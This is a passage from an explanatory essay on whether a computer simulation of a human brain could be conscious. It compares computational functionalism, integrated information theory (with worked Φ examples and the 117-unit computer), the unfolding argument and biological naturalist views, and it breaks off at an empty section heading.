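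If neural activity is enough for experience, the woman should see the same picture again even if her neurons are disconnected and kept in separate dishes in different cities. Most people find this hard to believe. But if she has no experience, then something other than the activity matters, because every neuron is firing just as it did when she saw the picture.

The replay is less awkward for a functionalist than for someone who thinks the firing itself produces experience. A functionalist can say that the replay destroys the computation, because each neuron now fires on instructions from a device, whatever its neighbours are doing. According to IIT, the replay also destroys the causal structure. It is harder for a biological naturalist, who has to decide whether neurons that are still alive but no longer influence one another could produce an experience.

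*Does neural computation feel like something?*, a later paper by the same three researchers, contains a harder case for functionalists. Suppose the devices are running while the woman looks at the original picture, so the recording matches what her neurons are about to do anyway. The devices change nothing in her brain. But they would have forced the neurons back to the recording if anything had gone differently, so her brain can no longer respond to other inputs. By the strict rule, her brain has stopped implementing its program, and the functionalist has to say she has stopped seeing the picture.

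The best reply is that the neurons still cause one another to fire as long as the devices don't intervene. Similarly, a learner driver who brakes at a red light has stopped the car herself, even if her instructor would have braked had she not. By contrast, when the recording drives disconnected neurons, they don't affect one another at all.

A functionalist who takes this view has to base consciousness on what the parts actually do to one another, not only on what they would have done. She still needs the condition about what they would have done, because the rock's earlier states also cause its later ones. The rock doesn't qualify because it has no separate parts whose effects on one another follow the program's rules.

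### Kanai and Ma's conditions

Kanai and Ma try to state the full requirement in their June 2026 paper. They distinguish four relations a computer might have to a brain.

| Relation | What it takes | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Someone uses the computer's states to represent the brain's | A program whose numbers stand for voltages |
| Implementation | The computer's states follow the program's rules for all the relevant inputs, under some mapping | A machine that follows the program only under an observer's clever coding |
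| Intrinsic realization | The computer implements the program, and the states in the mapping are real causal divisions in the machine | Registers that hold values and pass them on |
| Duplication | The computer also has the brain's relevant physical make-up | A second living brain |

They think that if consciousness is computational, it requires intrinsic realization. Simulation is not enough, because it depends on a user, and duplication is more than necessary.

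They explain the idea with a machine that has two memory registers, x and y, each holding 0 or 1. At each step it receives an input u, and its output is x. The rule is

new x = old y, new y = old x ⊕ u,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. If both registers start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, the successive outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. If an engineer resets y to 0 after the first step, every later output is 0.

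A giant table of responses would give the same outputs, but it has no part that does y's job, so the engineer would have nothing to reset. Kanai and Ma therefore compare systems by how their internal parts respond to interference, as well as by their outputs. A computer realizes the brain's organization, in their sense, if four conditions hold:

1. The computer is physically going through the states. A file containing a connectome isn't enough.
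2. Its states change as the brain's do. If we translate a brain state into a computer state and let the computer run, we get the same result as if we let the brain run and then translate.
3. The match also holds for other inputs and for interference with internal parts. A film of a brain fails here.
4. The computer includes counterparts of the body and surroundings if the brain's organization depends on them.

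The grouping of physical states must also come from the system's own dynamics. One test is whether the current group, together with the inputs and any interference, determines which group comes next. The rock's temperatures fail this test because knowing that the rock is in state a doesn't tell us whether it will go to state b.

They then prove that if a conscious property depends only on this kind of organization, and a computer realizes the organization of a conscious brain, the computer has the property too. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They also prove that an imperfect but close enough copy has nearly the same experience, provided that small differences in organization make only proportionately small differences to experience. Nobody has shown that this condition holds, and nobody knows how to measure how different two experiences are.

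The result doesn't prove the main premise, that consciousness depends on organization. The mathematics also covers only systems that move in discrete steps, have a finite number of states and involve no chance, and a brain doesn't obviously meet any of these conditions. Kanai and Ma also have no rule for choosing the level of description. The same system can have several sets of real causal divisions, some finer than others, and the answer may depend on which set counts.

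Their answer to Maudlin is also incomplete. They say that Olympia's attached copies don't count because they are idle, whereas the registers are in use at every step. But their own conditions may not exclude the copies, which respond lawfully when someone changes the water level. The problem can also arise inside the registers. Suppose both registers start at 0 and every input is 0, so both stay at 0 throughout. If someone jams them so that neither can hold a 1, the run doesn't change, but the machine no longer follows the rule. The registers are still in use at every step and have lost only an ability they never needed. A functionalist has to say either that the jam matters or that following the rule on the actual run was enough.

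### What an ordinary computer would have to do

A computer simulating the girl's brain would meet these conditions only if every feature of her brain that matters to consciousness had a counterpart in the machine. If those features are the firing of neurons, the machine must store a value for each neuron and use it in later steps. If an engineer changed the value for one neuron, the rest of the simulation would have to change as a real brain would if someone stimulated that neuron. The match would have to hold for events that never happen to her, such as a blow to the head, as well as for the scraped knee. A recording of the simulation would not qualify, even if it put every value in memory in the right order.

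An accurate simulation, unlike a recording, could pass many of these tests. When programmers change a value in one of the fly simulations, the activity of the other simulated neurons changes in response, whether or not anyone interprets the numbers.

The values are less clearly separate parts of the machine. An ordinary computer moves data around, so the value for a neuron may be stored in different places at different times. The processor also updates the values one after another, whereas both registers in the two-register machine change together. If x is 1, y is 0 and the input is 0, the next values of x and y should be 0 and 1. A processor that overwrote x before calculating y would get 0 and 0. The program therefore has to keep a temporary copy of the old x, which corresponds to nothing in the original machine.

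The two machines still match if we compare them only at the end of each full update. Those who take the program's variables to be the real parts will accept this match, but anyone looking at the hardware will see a processor, a memory and a temporary copy, arranged nothing like the original. Kanai and Ma don't choose between these descriptions, and say only that an ordinary computer "may or may not" satisfy their conditions.

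## A computer that simulates four logic gates

Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary computer has the internal organization of the brain it simulates. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) think they can work out that it doesn't. Their clearest case compares a system of four logic gates with a simple computer that simulates it perfectly. According to IIT, the gates have a very minimal experience that the computer doesn't reproduce.

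### From experience to Φ

IIT's supporters start with features they find in every experience, and ask what a physical system would have to be like to have them. Suppose you are sitting in a café. Your experience exists for you, not for an onlooker, and it is one specific experience out of many you could have had. You see the room as a whole, not as separate experiences of its left and right halves. Your experience includes some things and leaves out others, and it is structured, with the cup to the left of the spoon.

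In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) turn each feature of experience into a requirement about cause and effect. For example, because experience is a whole, the parts of a conscious system must affect one another in a way that separate parts could not. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) say that introspection doesn't clearly show one of these features, that experience has definite limits, though they find it a reasonable assumption.

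Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory Wiki*, divide the calculation of Φ into six steps, which go roughly as follows:

1. List the system's parts, usually units that are on or off, and the probability of each next state given each current state. Ideally, an experimenter finds these probabilities by putting the units into every possible state and seeing what follows.
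2. Choose a set of units to assess, and treat everything else as background.
3. Work out how far the set's current state narrows down its own previous and next states.
4. Divide the set into parts, replace the signals between the parts with noise, and see how much of this is lost. The division that makes the least difference determines the set's system integrated information, written φₛ.
5. Repeat this for every set that overlaps the first. The set with the highest φₛ is a "complex", and only complexes are conscious.
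6. Find the causes and effects of every group of units inside the complex, and the overlaps between them. Φ is the total.

So φₛ determines which parts of the world are conscious, and Φ measures how much consciousness each one has.

### Two units by hand

A much simplified version of steps 3 to 5 needs only two units, A and B. At each step, A takes B's old value and B takes A's. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will certainly be off and B on.

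Now cut the connection from A to B and let a coin toss supply B's input. A still copies B and turns off, but B turns on only half the time. The probability of the correct next state has fallen from 1 to ½, so the cut has cost

log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit.

Cutting the other connection also loses 1 bit, and cutting both loses 2. The pair's simplified φₛ is the smallest loss, 1 bit. Looking backwards gives the same result, because the previous state must also have been A off and B on.

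| Pair | Rule | Cheapest cut | Simplified φₛ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping | A copies B, and B copies A | Either connection | 1 bit |
| Separate | Each unit keeps its own value | Anywhere between them, since they have no connection | 0 |
| One-way | A keeps its value, and B copies A | From B to A, where there is no connection | 0 |

In all three pairs, the current state completely determines the next one, but only the swapping pair is integrated. In the one-way pair, A affects B but B never affects A, so a cut from B to A changes nothing. For the same reason, φₛ is always zero for a whole feed-forward network, in which signals never return to an earlier unit.

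Suppose we add a third unit, C, which copies B. C affects neither A nor B, so the set of all three scores zero and the complex is still A and B.

The full calculation also weights the probabilities, adjusts for how many connections a cut could break, and checks whether larger or slower units would give a higher score. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of units. According to Albantakis (2025), *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, a typical example in the IIT literature has three to six units.

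### The 117-unit computer

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised 2025), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues studied four logic gates, P, Q, R and S, and designed a computer of 117 similar units that simulates them.

Four of the computer's units hold the current values of P, Q, R and S. The program contains a table that gives the next state of PQRS for each possible state. Four on-off units have 16 possible states, and the table stores four new values for each, so it takes 64 bits. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one signal out of many, uses the current state to look up the next one. Other units store the result until a clock lets the four values change. The computer needs eight updates for each step of PQRS, but it otherwise goes through the same sequence of states for as long as it runs.

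| | PQRS | The computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per step of PQRS | 1 | 8 |
| The system as a whole | One complex | Not a complex (φₛ = 0) |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for such a small system | 6 or less in each complex |

The computer breaks up because its parts communicate through a few central components. The program affects the multiplexer, for example, but the multiplexer doesn't change the program. A system of 117 units has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ states, too many to check one by one, but Marshall and colleagues explain that these bottlenecks allow shortcuts, which made the calculation possible.

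Findlay and colleagues also had the computer simulate four units called WXYZ, which follow Rule 110, a simple rule that can carry out any computation from a suitable starting row. The causes and effects within WXYZ are very different from those within PQRS, but the computer still consisted of small, simple complexes much like those it had before, because a new program changes the values in the computer's memory but not its connections. So if the computer has any experiences, it has 24 tiny ones that have little to do with what it simulates.

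If we count eight updates as one step and consider only the four units that hold the simulated values, the computer does just what PQRS does. Someone could therefore object that Findlay and colleagues looked at the wrong parts. IIT allows large, slow units, but each has to be integrated in its own right, and we can't group parts a certain way just because the result matches the program. Marshall and colleagues report that the computer still doesn't reproduce the causes and effects within PQRS when they treat its gates and registers as larger units. IIT therefore gives a rule for choosing between descriptions of a computer, whereas Kanai and Ma give none.

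*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* makes a similar point with three circuits that could each run a tollbooth by counting eight coins and then opening the gate. The circuits even move between their overall states in the same way, but their parts are connected differently, so according to IIT they differ in experience.

A functionalist can accept all these calculations. They show that IIT and computational functionalism conflict, but not which is right. Apart from IIT, we have no reason to think PQRS feels anything.

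### From gates to neurons

Marshall and colleagues argue that the same design could be extended to simulate any system and would remain just as fragmented. If so, the result applies to a computer simulating the neurons of a human brain. Findlay and colleagues are slightly more cautious and say this is "possibly" true of neurons.

Tononi and Koch had already drawn this conclusion in their 2015 article *Consciousness*. They compare a simulated brain to a simulated giant star. A real star's mass bends space and time around it, but simulating a star doesn't bend them around the computer. The computer is as real as the brain, so they assess the computer's own causes and effects, not those of the brain it represents. Shanahan, whose Twin Tononi thought experiment was meant to challenge this view, says they think the computer's Φ would be low because each transistor depends on only a tiny part of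 the machine, whatever program is running.

The simulated star resembles Searle's rainstorm, but Tononi and Koch have a better argument than he did. IIT defines the causal powers that a simulated brain lacks, which Searle never identified. If the definition is right, the simulated girl would not be conscious whether programmers grew her from an egg or scanned an adult, even if they simulated every molecule in her brain.

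The calculation for 117 idealized gates is more secure than its extension to a real computer. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system, and that it isn't well defined for one, because the calculation needs separate parts and separate moments, while physicists' best theories describe the world with continuous fields. They think IIT would have to be rewritten in terms of fields. An ordinary computer's bottlenecks would probably still count against its being conscious, but nobody has shown this.

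### Brain-like hardware

IIT doesn't require living cells for consciousness. In neuromorphic hardware, engineers build artificial neurons as physical circuits and connect them somewhat like real neurons. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of IIT, reports Tononi and Koch's claim that an electronic device with connections and activity like the brain's would be conscious, but an ordinary computer emulating the same brain would not.

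Marshall and colleagues leave open whether existing neuromorphic machines would qualify. They propose to model one while it simulates a small system like PQRS. The machine might have almost no integrated structure, a rich structure unrelated to the system it simulates, or a rich structure that matches it. They also want to add randomness to both systems, because they now think a conscious system needs some real indeterminism to have alternative states of its own.

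If engineers ran the simulated girl's brain on an ordinary computer and then built the same network of neurons in brain-like hardware, both versions of her would cry after scraping a knee. According to IIT, only the version in brain-like hardware could feel the pain as a girl would.

IIT could therefore explain why moving the work of a patient's replaced neurons from many chips to a single computer matters. It also makes a sudden loss of experience less strange than it seemed to Chalmers. The complex is whichever set of parts has the highest φₛ, so one small change could give a different set the highest value. But the patient would then lose an experience, or have it shrink abruptly, while insisting that nothing had changed.

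Like IIT, recurrent processing theory could make hardware matter. It holds that signals that only travel forward through the visual system are unconscious, and that consciousness may begin when later areas send signals back. *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that this could be a claim about an algorithm, which a computer could run, or about physical parts that constrain one another. If it is about physical parts, a program with loops might not be enough for consciousness.

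### Evidence from the brain

IIT offers an explanation for some facts about the brain that might otherwise puzzle us. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, yet it isn't essential for consciousness. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to its layout of many similar modules with mostly one-way connections. During some seizures, people lose consciousness although their neurons are highly active. According to IIT, this happens because the neurons fire together and can take up only a few patterns.

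The theory also inspired a medical test. Doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place, while in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it tends to stay local and uniform. A score based on this difference, the perturbational complexity index, helps doctors assess brain-injured patients who can't respond.

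This is good evidence that consciousness in humans goes with a mixture of integration and variety, but much weaker evidence that consciousness *is* integrated cause and effect. Barrett and colleagues distinguish "weak" IIT, the search for brain measurements that track consciousness, from "strong" IIT, the claim that experience in any system is identical to the mathematical structure the theory describes. They say the magnetic-pulse results fit weak IIT, and arguably fit some rival theories just as well. Only strong IIT implies anything about PQRS or a simulated brain.

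Strong IIT also implies that some very simple objects are conscious. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. His supporters even explain our experience of space by grid-like connections among neurons. Many people will find it hard to believe that a useless grid has a rich experience while a simulated child who talks and cries has none. But this strangeness doesn't prove IIT false, just as the strangeness of Block's nation doesn't refute functionalism.

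### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that no experiment could support IIT's central claim. They started from the fact that a feed-forward network can copy the behaviour of any network with loops for as long as we like.

To do this for the swapping pair, an engineer makes a new pair of units for each step. The second pair takes its values from the first, the third from the second, and so on. Signals only travel forward, so the chain as a whole scores zero, but its last pair has the values that A and B would have reached. If the original pair also receives inputs, each new pair receives the input for its step.

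If a brain can be treated as a network that updates once a millisecond, unfolding an hour of its activity would take 3.6 million copies of the brain, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ artificial neurons. Nobody could build this network, but the argument requires only that it be possible in principle.

Suppose someone asks a woman and her unfolded copy whether a pinprick hurts. Both say yes, and they would give the same answer to every other question in the hour. IIT implies that the woman feels the pinprick and the copy doesn't. Scientists test theories of consciousness mainly by comparing predictions with what people say and do. If they trust the copy's report, they have to reject IIT. Otherwise they need some other reason to trust the woman's, because any experiment that relied on reports would have given the same result with the copy.

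Supporters of IIT reply that reporting an experience is different from having one. Albantakis writes that we can validate a theory of consciousness only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report on it. Marshall and colleagues would then apply the theory to animals and machines, with more confidence the better it had done in humans. Physicists reason in a similar way when they estimate the temperature at the centre of the Sun without measuring it directly.

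The reply shows that scientists can test a good deal of IIT, such as its predictions about which parts of the brain are involved in experience. It is less successful for the part that matters to simulation. In a healthy adult, the computation and the physical connections are always found together. An experiment on healthy adults can show that damage to both removes experience, but it can't easily show which of the two was responsible. A functionalist can extrapolate from that result to the simulated girl, while a supporter of IIT extrapolates from it to the grid.

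In a 2022 reply, Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig argued that first-person experience can't be used to defend theories like IIT. The unfolded copy would also claim to know from its own case that it was conscious, so supporters of IIT have to explain why that claim is evidence when they make it but not when the copy does.

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel had already made the problem more general in 2021. They treated a test of a theory as a comparison between the experience the theory predicts from a system's internal workings and the experience scientists infer from its reports or behaviour. If the internal workings can change while the reports stay the same, the prediction and the inference will disagree for some system, and the theory fails. If the internal workings can never change without the reports changing too, the prediction and the inference always agree, and no test can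 count against the theory.

Jake Hanson and Sara Walker apply similar reasoning in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020). They consider IIT already falsified if scientists describe a system as an automaton with a single label for each overall state, because systems with the same description can then have different values of Φ. They consider IIT unfalsifiable if scientists describe the system part by part, as Chalmers proposed in order to exclude the rock. They conclude that a theory's predictions should change only when the evidence for consciousness changes.

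IIT isn't the only theory that would fail this strict requirement. Most functionalists want to deny that a giant table of responses is conscious, although it would give the same reports as a person. Kanai and Ma count internal mechanisms too, so they can also treat a network and its unfolded copy differently. A biological naturalist expects a silicon brain to make the same reports without having the same experience. If the unfolding argument ruled out IIT, it would also rule out much of what IIT's opponents believe. The argument therefore shows the limits of reports as evidence more than it gives a special reason to reject IIT. It also doesn't show that the simulated girl is conscious.

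### The 2025 experiment

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an adversarial collaboration, a study that supporters of rival theories help to design. It tested IIT and global neuronal workspace theory. According to workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain plays a large part in this. The two sides agreed on their predictions, and on what would count against them, before seeing the results.

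The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes on a screen for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They measured brain blood flow in some participants and the brain's magnetic fields in others. A smaller group had electrodes inside their skulls for epilepsy treatment.

| What the researchers looked for | IIT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brain areas with information about the picture | Mainly the back of the cortex | Found at the back, but some also at the front |
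| How long the activity lasts | As long as the person sees the picture | Confirmed in some areas at the back |
| Synchronized activity among areas at the back | As long as the person sees the picture | Not found |

The missing synchronization was a serious failure for IIT, because synchronization was supposed to reflect the connections that unify an experience. Workspace theory did no better. It predicted a burst of activity when the picture disappeared, but that burst was mostly absent, and the front of the brain carried less information about the picture than the theory required.

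These results don't bear directly on simulations. Nobody calculated the Φ of anyone's brain, and the predictions relied on extra assumptions about which areas were involved and how to detect their interaction. Even if IIT had passed every test, a functionalist could have said that the computation needed for consciousness takes place at the back of the brain. The results matter indirectly, as Scientific American suggests, because the two theories differ on machine consciousness. Evidence from human brains that supported either theory would make its view of machines more credible, but these results don't support either one much.

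Another of IIT's predictions, closer to the dispute, is that disabling neurons that are silent but able to fire should change an experience even though the brain's activity stays the same, because experience depends on what neurons could do. Albantakis says researchers are now testing this. Similarly, in Maudlin's story about Olympia, jamming some motionless machinery seems to end a toothache. Maudlin found that unacceptable, but a supporter of IIT can accept that disabling an unused part changes an experience. If experiments confirmed the prediction, Maudlin's objection to functionalism would look weaker too, because functionalists also rely on what a system would have done.

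### An argument from chip design

In 2024, Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig published a different argument against conscious computers. It is about how manufacturers design and test chips, not how the parts are connected, and it doesn't use Φ. They call it a no-go theorem, physicists' term for a proof that something is impossible under certain assumptions.

Engineers decide in advance how a processor's states should follow one another, then check the design and suppress anything that would make the chip depart from it. The argument's main additional assumption, called dynamical relevance, is that if a system is conscious, its consciousness affects how its states change over time. On a working chip, the design determines how the states change, so consciousness can't affect them. Kleiner and Ludwig conclude that a program running on such chips can't be conscious. They were writing about AI systems,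 but the same reasoning would apply to a simulated brain running on the same processors.

Most people believe a weaker version of the assumption, that consciousness affects what we do. We think a child pulls her hand away from a flame because it hurts. The theorem also requires consciousness to change what happens compared with what the computation alone would produce. A functionalist thinks the pain is part of the computation, so it affects what the child does even when the chip follows its design exactly. In the same way, a chess program's plan to take your queen can explain its next move without altering how a transistor works.

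The assumption also conflicts with IIT. Albantakis observes that it would rule out consciousness in any toy model whose behaviour we can fully predict from its physical rules. PQRS is such a model, so the theorem implies that it isn't conscious, whereas IIT implies that it is. The theorem and IIT could also conflict over a brain-like chip that engineers had designed and tested to follow fixed rules, because such a chip could still have a high Φ.

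If dynamical relevance is true of brains, a program that calculated a brain's activity from ordinary chemistry would leave out the difference that consciousness makes to that activity, so the simulated girl should eventually behave differently from a real one. Biologists have not found neurons doing anything other than what their physics and chemistry would lead us to expect, though they are nowhere near being able to check this for a whole brain.

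## The living neuron: whether the chemistry matters

In the fly simulations, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. A living neuron also releases chemicals in several directions, disturbs the electric field around it, repairs its own membrane and burns sugar to stay alive. Biological naturalists suspect that some of this activity helps make a brain conscious. If so, a computer could track every molecule in the simulated girl's head and still lack something that consciousness requires.

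People who worry that a neuron's chemistry matters may mean that it is too complicated to compute, or that even an accurate computation of it would not be enough for consciousness. Campero and colleagues sort objections by their force, which helps to separate these two worries. Some objections count only against computational functionalism and leave conscious digital machines possible. Others give practical reasons for doubt, and the strongest rule such machines out altogether. The first worry is usually a practical objection, which better measurements and faster computers could remove, while the second would remain even if computers were infinitely fast.

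### Nitric oxide

Most neurotransmitters cross a narrow gap from one neuron to the next, but nitric oxide passes through cell membranes and spreads in every direction. Certain neurons make it when calcium enters them, and it can change how much transmitter nearby cells release. Seth reports that the philosopher Rosa Cao used this example in 2022 to argue that silicon parts probably couldn't take over a neuron's work, because a chip would have to detect nitric oxide at an unmanageable number of places.

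A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. The concentration C of the gas changes according to

∂C/∂t = D∇²C − kC + S,

where D is how readily it spreads, k is how fast it breaks down and S is how much the cells at that point are making. Suppose that D is 3,300 square micrometres per second and that half of the gas disappears every tenth of a second. It then typically spreads √(D/k), or about 22 micrometres, from its source. With one synapse per cubic micrometre, a sphere of that radius contains more than 40,000 synapses.

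That is a serious difficulty for a surgeon who wants to replace one neuron with a chip, but a smaller one for programmers who simulate the whole brain. They can divide its 1.2 litres into cubes 10 micrometres wide and store one nitric oxide concentration for each. A large supercomputer could hold these 1.2 × 10¹² numbers, which take up about 5 terabytes, and update them about 200 times per simulated second. The bigger problem would be that nobody has measured how much nitric oxide each neuron makes.

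Cao argues more broadly that brains evolved by reusing whatever parts were available, so each part came to depend on many others, and few other materials could satisfy all of those dependencies at once. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build a perfect silicon neuron. It is a weaker objection to a molecular simulation, which would copy the dependencies along with the parts. To show that simulated nitric oxide wasn't enough, someone would have to argue that the gas matters to experience apart from its effects on other cells.

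### Spikes that protect the cell

A neuron's mitochondria, which supply its energy, make ATP by passing electrons along a chain of proteins to oxygen. If the neuron uses little ATP, electrons back up along the chain, and some escape and form reactive oxygen species, molecules that damage the cell. When the neuron fires, sodium rushes in, and pumping it out again uses ATP, which gets the electrons moving again. In 2023 Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels proposed that neurons sometimes fire for this reason, without input from other neurons.

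Seth concludes that a neuron's firing can't be separated from its metabolism. A protective spike reaches other neurons like any other spike, so a simulation that ignored metabolism would get part of the brain's signalling wrong. Seth says Chintaluri and Vogels showed that some spikes are protective, which slightly overstates their evidence because they mainly built computer models. One of these reproduced changes in the firing of fruit fly neurons involved in sleep. The models also show that a program can include the link between metabolism and firing.

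The simulated girl's neurons could therefore fire protective spikes at the right moments, but nothing in the computer would need protecting from oxygen. A biological naturalist may think this difference matters.

### Electric fields

When ions cross a neuron's membrane, they change the voltage in the fluid outside. In a uniform fluid, a current I changes the voltage at a distance r by

V = I / (4πσr),

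where σ is how well the fluid conducts. At 0.3 siemens per metre, a current of one nanoampere produces less than 3 millionths of a volt at a distance of 100 micrometres. That is far too little to make a neuron fire, but the effects of thousands of neurons acting together add up. In slices of rat cortex, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues found in 2011 that a field could influence when a neuron fired even if it changed the cell's voltage by less than half a millivolt.

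A program can calculate these fields with the same kind of formula. A human brain has about 3.7 × 10²¹ pairs of neurons, but a programmer can treat a distant group of neurons as a single source, as astronomers do with distant stars when they simulate a galaxy.

Some theorists think the field itself is the physical basis of experience, in which case calculating it wouldn't be enough. The computer has its own electric fields, but they depend on the layout of its circuits, not on the girl's brain. In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, Godfrey-Smith similarly proposes that consciousness arises from electrical oscillations that move across the membranes of living brain cells. He thinks artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce them.

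This proposal at least identifies a physical process, which Searle never did when he talked about the brain's causal powers. But the proposal is as hard to test as a claim about the brain's proteins, because anything that disrupts the oscillations also changes which neurons fire and when.

### Timing and chaos

A real neuron can fire at any moment, while a digital simulation advances in small steps and rounds its numbers. In a chaotic system, the resulting errors grow. Suppose an error doubles every 10 milliseconds. If the computer works to 16 digits, a rounding error will grow as large as the number it affects after about 53 doublings, or half a second. Working to 32 digits would add only about another half-second, so no digital copy could match a particular brain's spikes for long.

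In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Ulysse Klatzmann and Adrien Doerig compare simulating a brain to modeling the weather. Forecasts soon go wrong, but a model can still produce storms of the right size and shape, because even a chaotic system keeps to certain patterns. A simulated brain could also diverge from the original and still do only what that kind of brain does. Two identical living brains would diverge too, because their molecules jostle at random, and nobody would expect either to lose consciousness. So if exact timing matters, the reason can't be that a brain has to follow one exact path.

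Someone could still insist that experience needs events to unfold continuously in real time. The programmers could run the girl's brain at a hundredth of normal speed, or stop it on Friday and restart it on Monday, and she would notice nothing. Some biological naturalists think this ability to stop and restart separates a simulation from a living thing.

### Staying alive

A neuron can last a lifetime, but it replaces most of its proteins within weeks, and without energy it starts to die within minutes. Biologists call a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it continually rebuilds its own parts and boundary. A computer isn't autopoietic, and neither is a car factory, because it makes cars and not its own walls.

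The philosopher Evan Thompson connects this to what he calls sense-making. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium needs energy to avoid falling apart, whereas nothing is good or bad for a rock. On this view, a creature's feelings grow out of its struggle to keep existing, and nothing is good or bad for a program that only represents that struggle.

*Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) adds that a simulation can be suspended indefinitely, while the physical system it represents cannot, and calls this difference "philosophically decisive". But fertility clinics freeze human embryos for years with their chemistry almost stopped, and some of those embryos grow into healthy children. Surviving a pause therefore doesn't show that something isn't alive, or that it can't become conscious later.

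The better argument is that if the simulated girl starves while the system is running, the processor is unharmed. An engineer could change this by wiring the computer's cooling fan to stop when she stops eating. The machine's survival would then depend on hers, but it is hard to believe that this wiring could give her feelings. Thompson's supporters can answer that a living thing's needs must come from its own organization, not from an engineer's wiring.

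But risk alone isn't enough. Hinrichs and colleagues study dusty plasmas, electrically charged gases in which grains of dust form spirals that collapse as soon as the energy supply stops. They argue that these spirals meet the physical conditions they set for minimal autonomy, but they don't claim that the plasmas are alive.

Of the candidates, metabolism is the least protected by being hard to compute, since whole-cell models already calculate much of the metabolism of a bacterium. The objection has to be that calculated metabolism isn't enough. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* accepts that a simulated metabolism differs physically from a real one, but argues that this difference alone doesn't show consciousness needs biology. People can be terrified of drowning in a dream when they are in no danger. A biological naturalist will reply that the dreamer's cells are still working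 to stay alive. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the fear depends on that work.

### Block's meat machines

Ned Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026) is the most careful recent statement of the idea that the material mechanism might matter for consciousness. According to Chirimuuta's *Evidencing Biological Naturalism* (2026), Block sees a dispute over whether computational roles or the physical mechanisms that realize them determine consciousness. A neuron's role is the part it plays in a computation. "Subcomputational" mechanisms realize the computation without being part of it, and Block suggests that some of them may be necessary for experience.

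Block pays most attention to the brain's combination of electrical and chemical signalling. Comb jellies, probably the earliest branch of the animal family tree, have a nervous system that he describes as almost entirely electrical. The animals that scientists consider plausibly conscious, from insects to mammals, use both kinds of signal. Block takes this as a hint that chemical signalling provides something that electrical signalling alone doesn't.

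It is only a hint, since it rests largely on one unusual group of animals. Chemical synapses may simply have made learning and inhibition easier, which allowed more complicated behaviour. Block considers this possibility, and SelfAwarePatterns notes that he admits some electrical synapses can inhibit neurons too.

Block also accepts that the particular ions in our neurons aren't essential. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing a podcast interview with him in January 2026, describes him as open to consciousness in a system where different chemical reactions carried out the same sort of physiology. But if sodium is replaceable, it is hard to say why chemistry isn't. SelfAwarePatterns argues that any realizer also fills some lower-level role. For example, a sodium channel realizes part of a neuron's firing, but letting in sodium at the right voltage is itself a role that another mechanism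 might fill.

Block answers that if we keep looking at lower levels, we eventually reach something that isn't computation. He is probably right, unless the universe itself consists of information. But experience may not depend on anything at that level, and Block himself says it would take a breakthrough to explain why biology would be crucial.

His hypothesis would change which systems we should worry about. If consciousness depends on roles, an accurate simulation of a human brain is a much better candidate for it than a living fly, but the fly is the better candidate if consciousness depends on electrochemical mechanisms.

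### Seth's argument from life

Seth tries to explain why life would matter, starting from predictive processing, a theory of how the brain perceives. In this theory, the brain continually guesses what is causing its sensory signals, compares the signals it expects with those it receives, and corrects the guess. When you see a cup, you experience the brain's best guess.

The brain makes similar guesses about the inside of the body, but mainly to control it. For example, blood pressure rises as you stand up so that you don't faint. Seth thinks emotions come from these predictions, and that this is why they feel good or bad, whereas seeing a cup mainly tells you what is there. Each neuron also has to regulate itself to survive.

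Seth then turns to the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. Living things have to stay within a narrow range of states, such as a body temperature near 37 degrees. According to the principle, they do this by keeping a quantity called variational free energy low, which under certain assumptions amounts to reducing prediction errors. Seth suggests that metabolism and perception may therefore be, in some physical sense, the same process. If so, the basis of experience includes the chemistry that keeps cells alive. He acknowledges that researchers still dispute both the principle and what the supposed equivalence means.

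The psychological part of this argument is the most convincing. It would explain why so much of our experience concerns our bodies and why pain is unpleasant. But a system's origins don't settle what else could do the same job. Feathers probably evolved to keep dinosaurs warm, but they would still work for flight on an animal that never got cold. Programs can also make predictions and correct them, and the simulated girl's brain would regulate a simulated body. Seth replies that such algorithms are "pale shadows" of what happens in a living body, but he can show this only if the free energy part of the argument succeeds.

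*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* accepted Seth's article for publication with commentaries by other researchers. One objection in the commentaries is that most of the properties he discusses might not be unique to living things, so biological naturalists need to define their view more exactly. The dusty plasmas illustrate the problem. Seth allows that life need not be based on carbon, and he defers the question of what counts as a living system. He also grants that what looks like an intrinsic property of living matter might turn out to be a pattern of organization at a finer scale. This concession is important because a molecular simulation might reproduce that pattern.

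### Computations that die with their hardware

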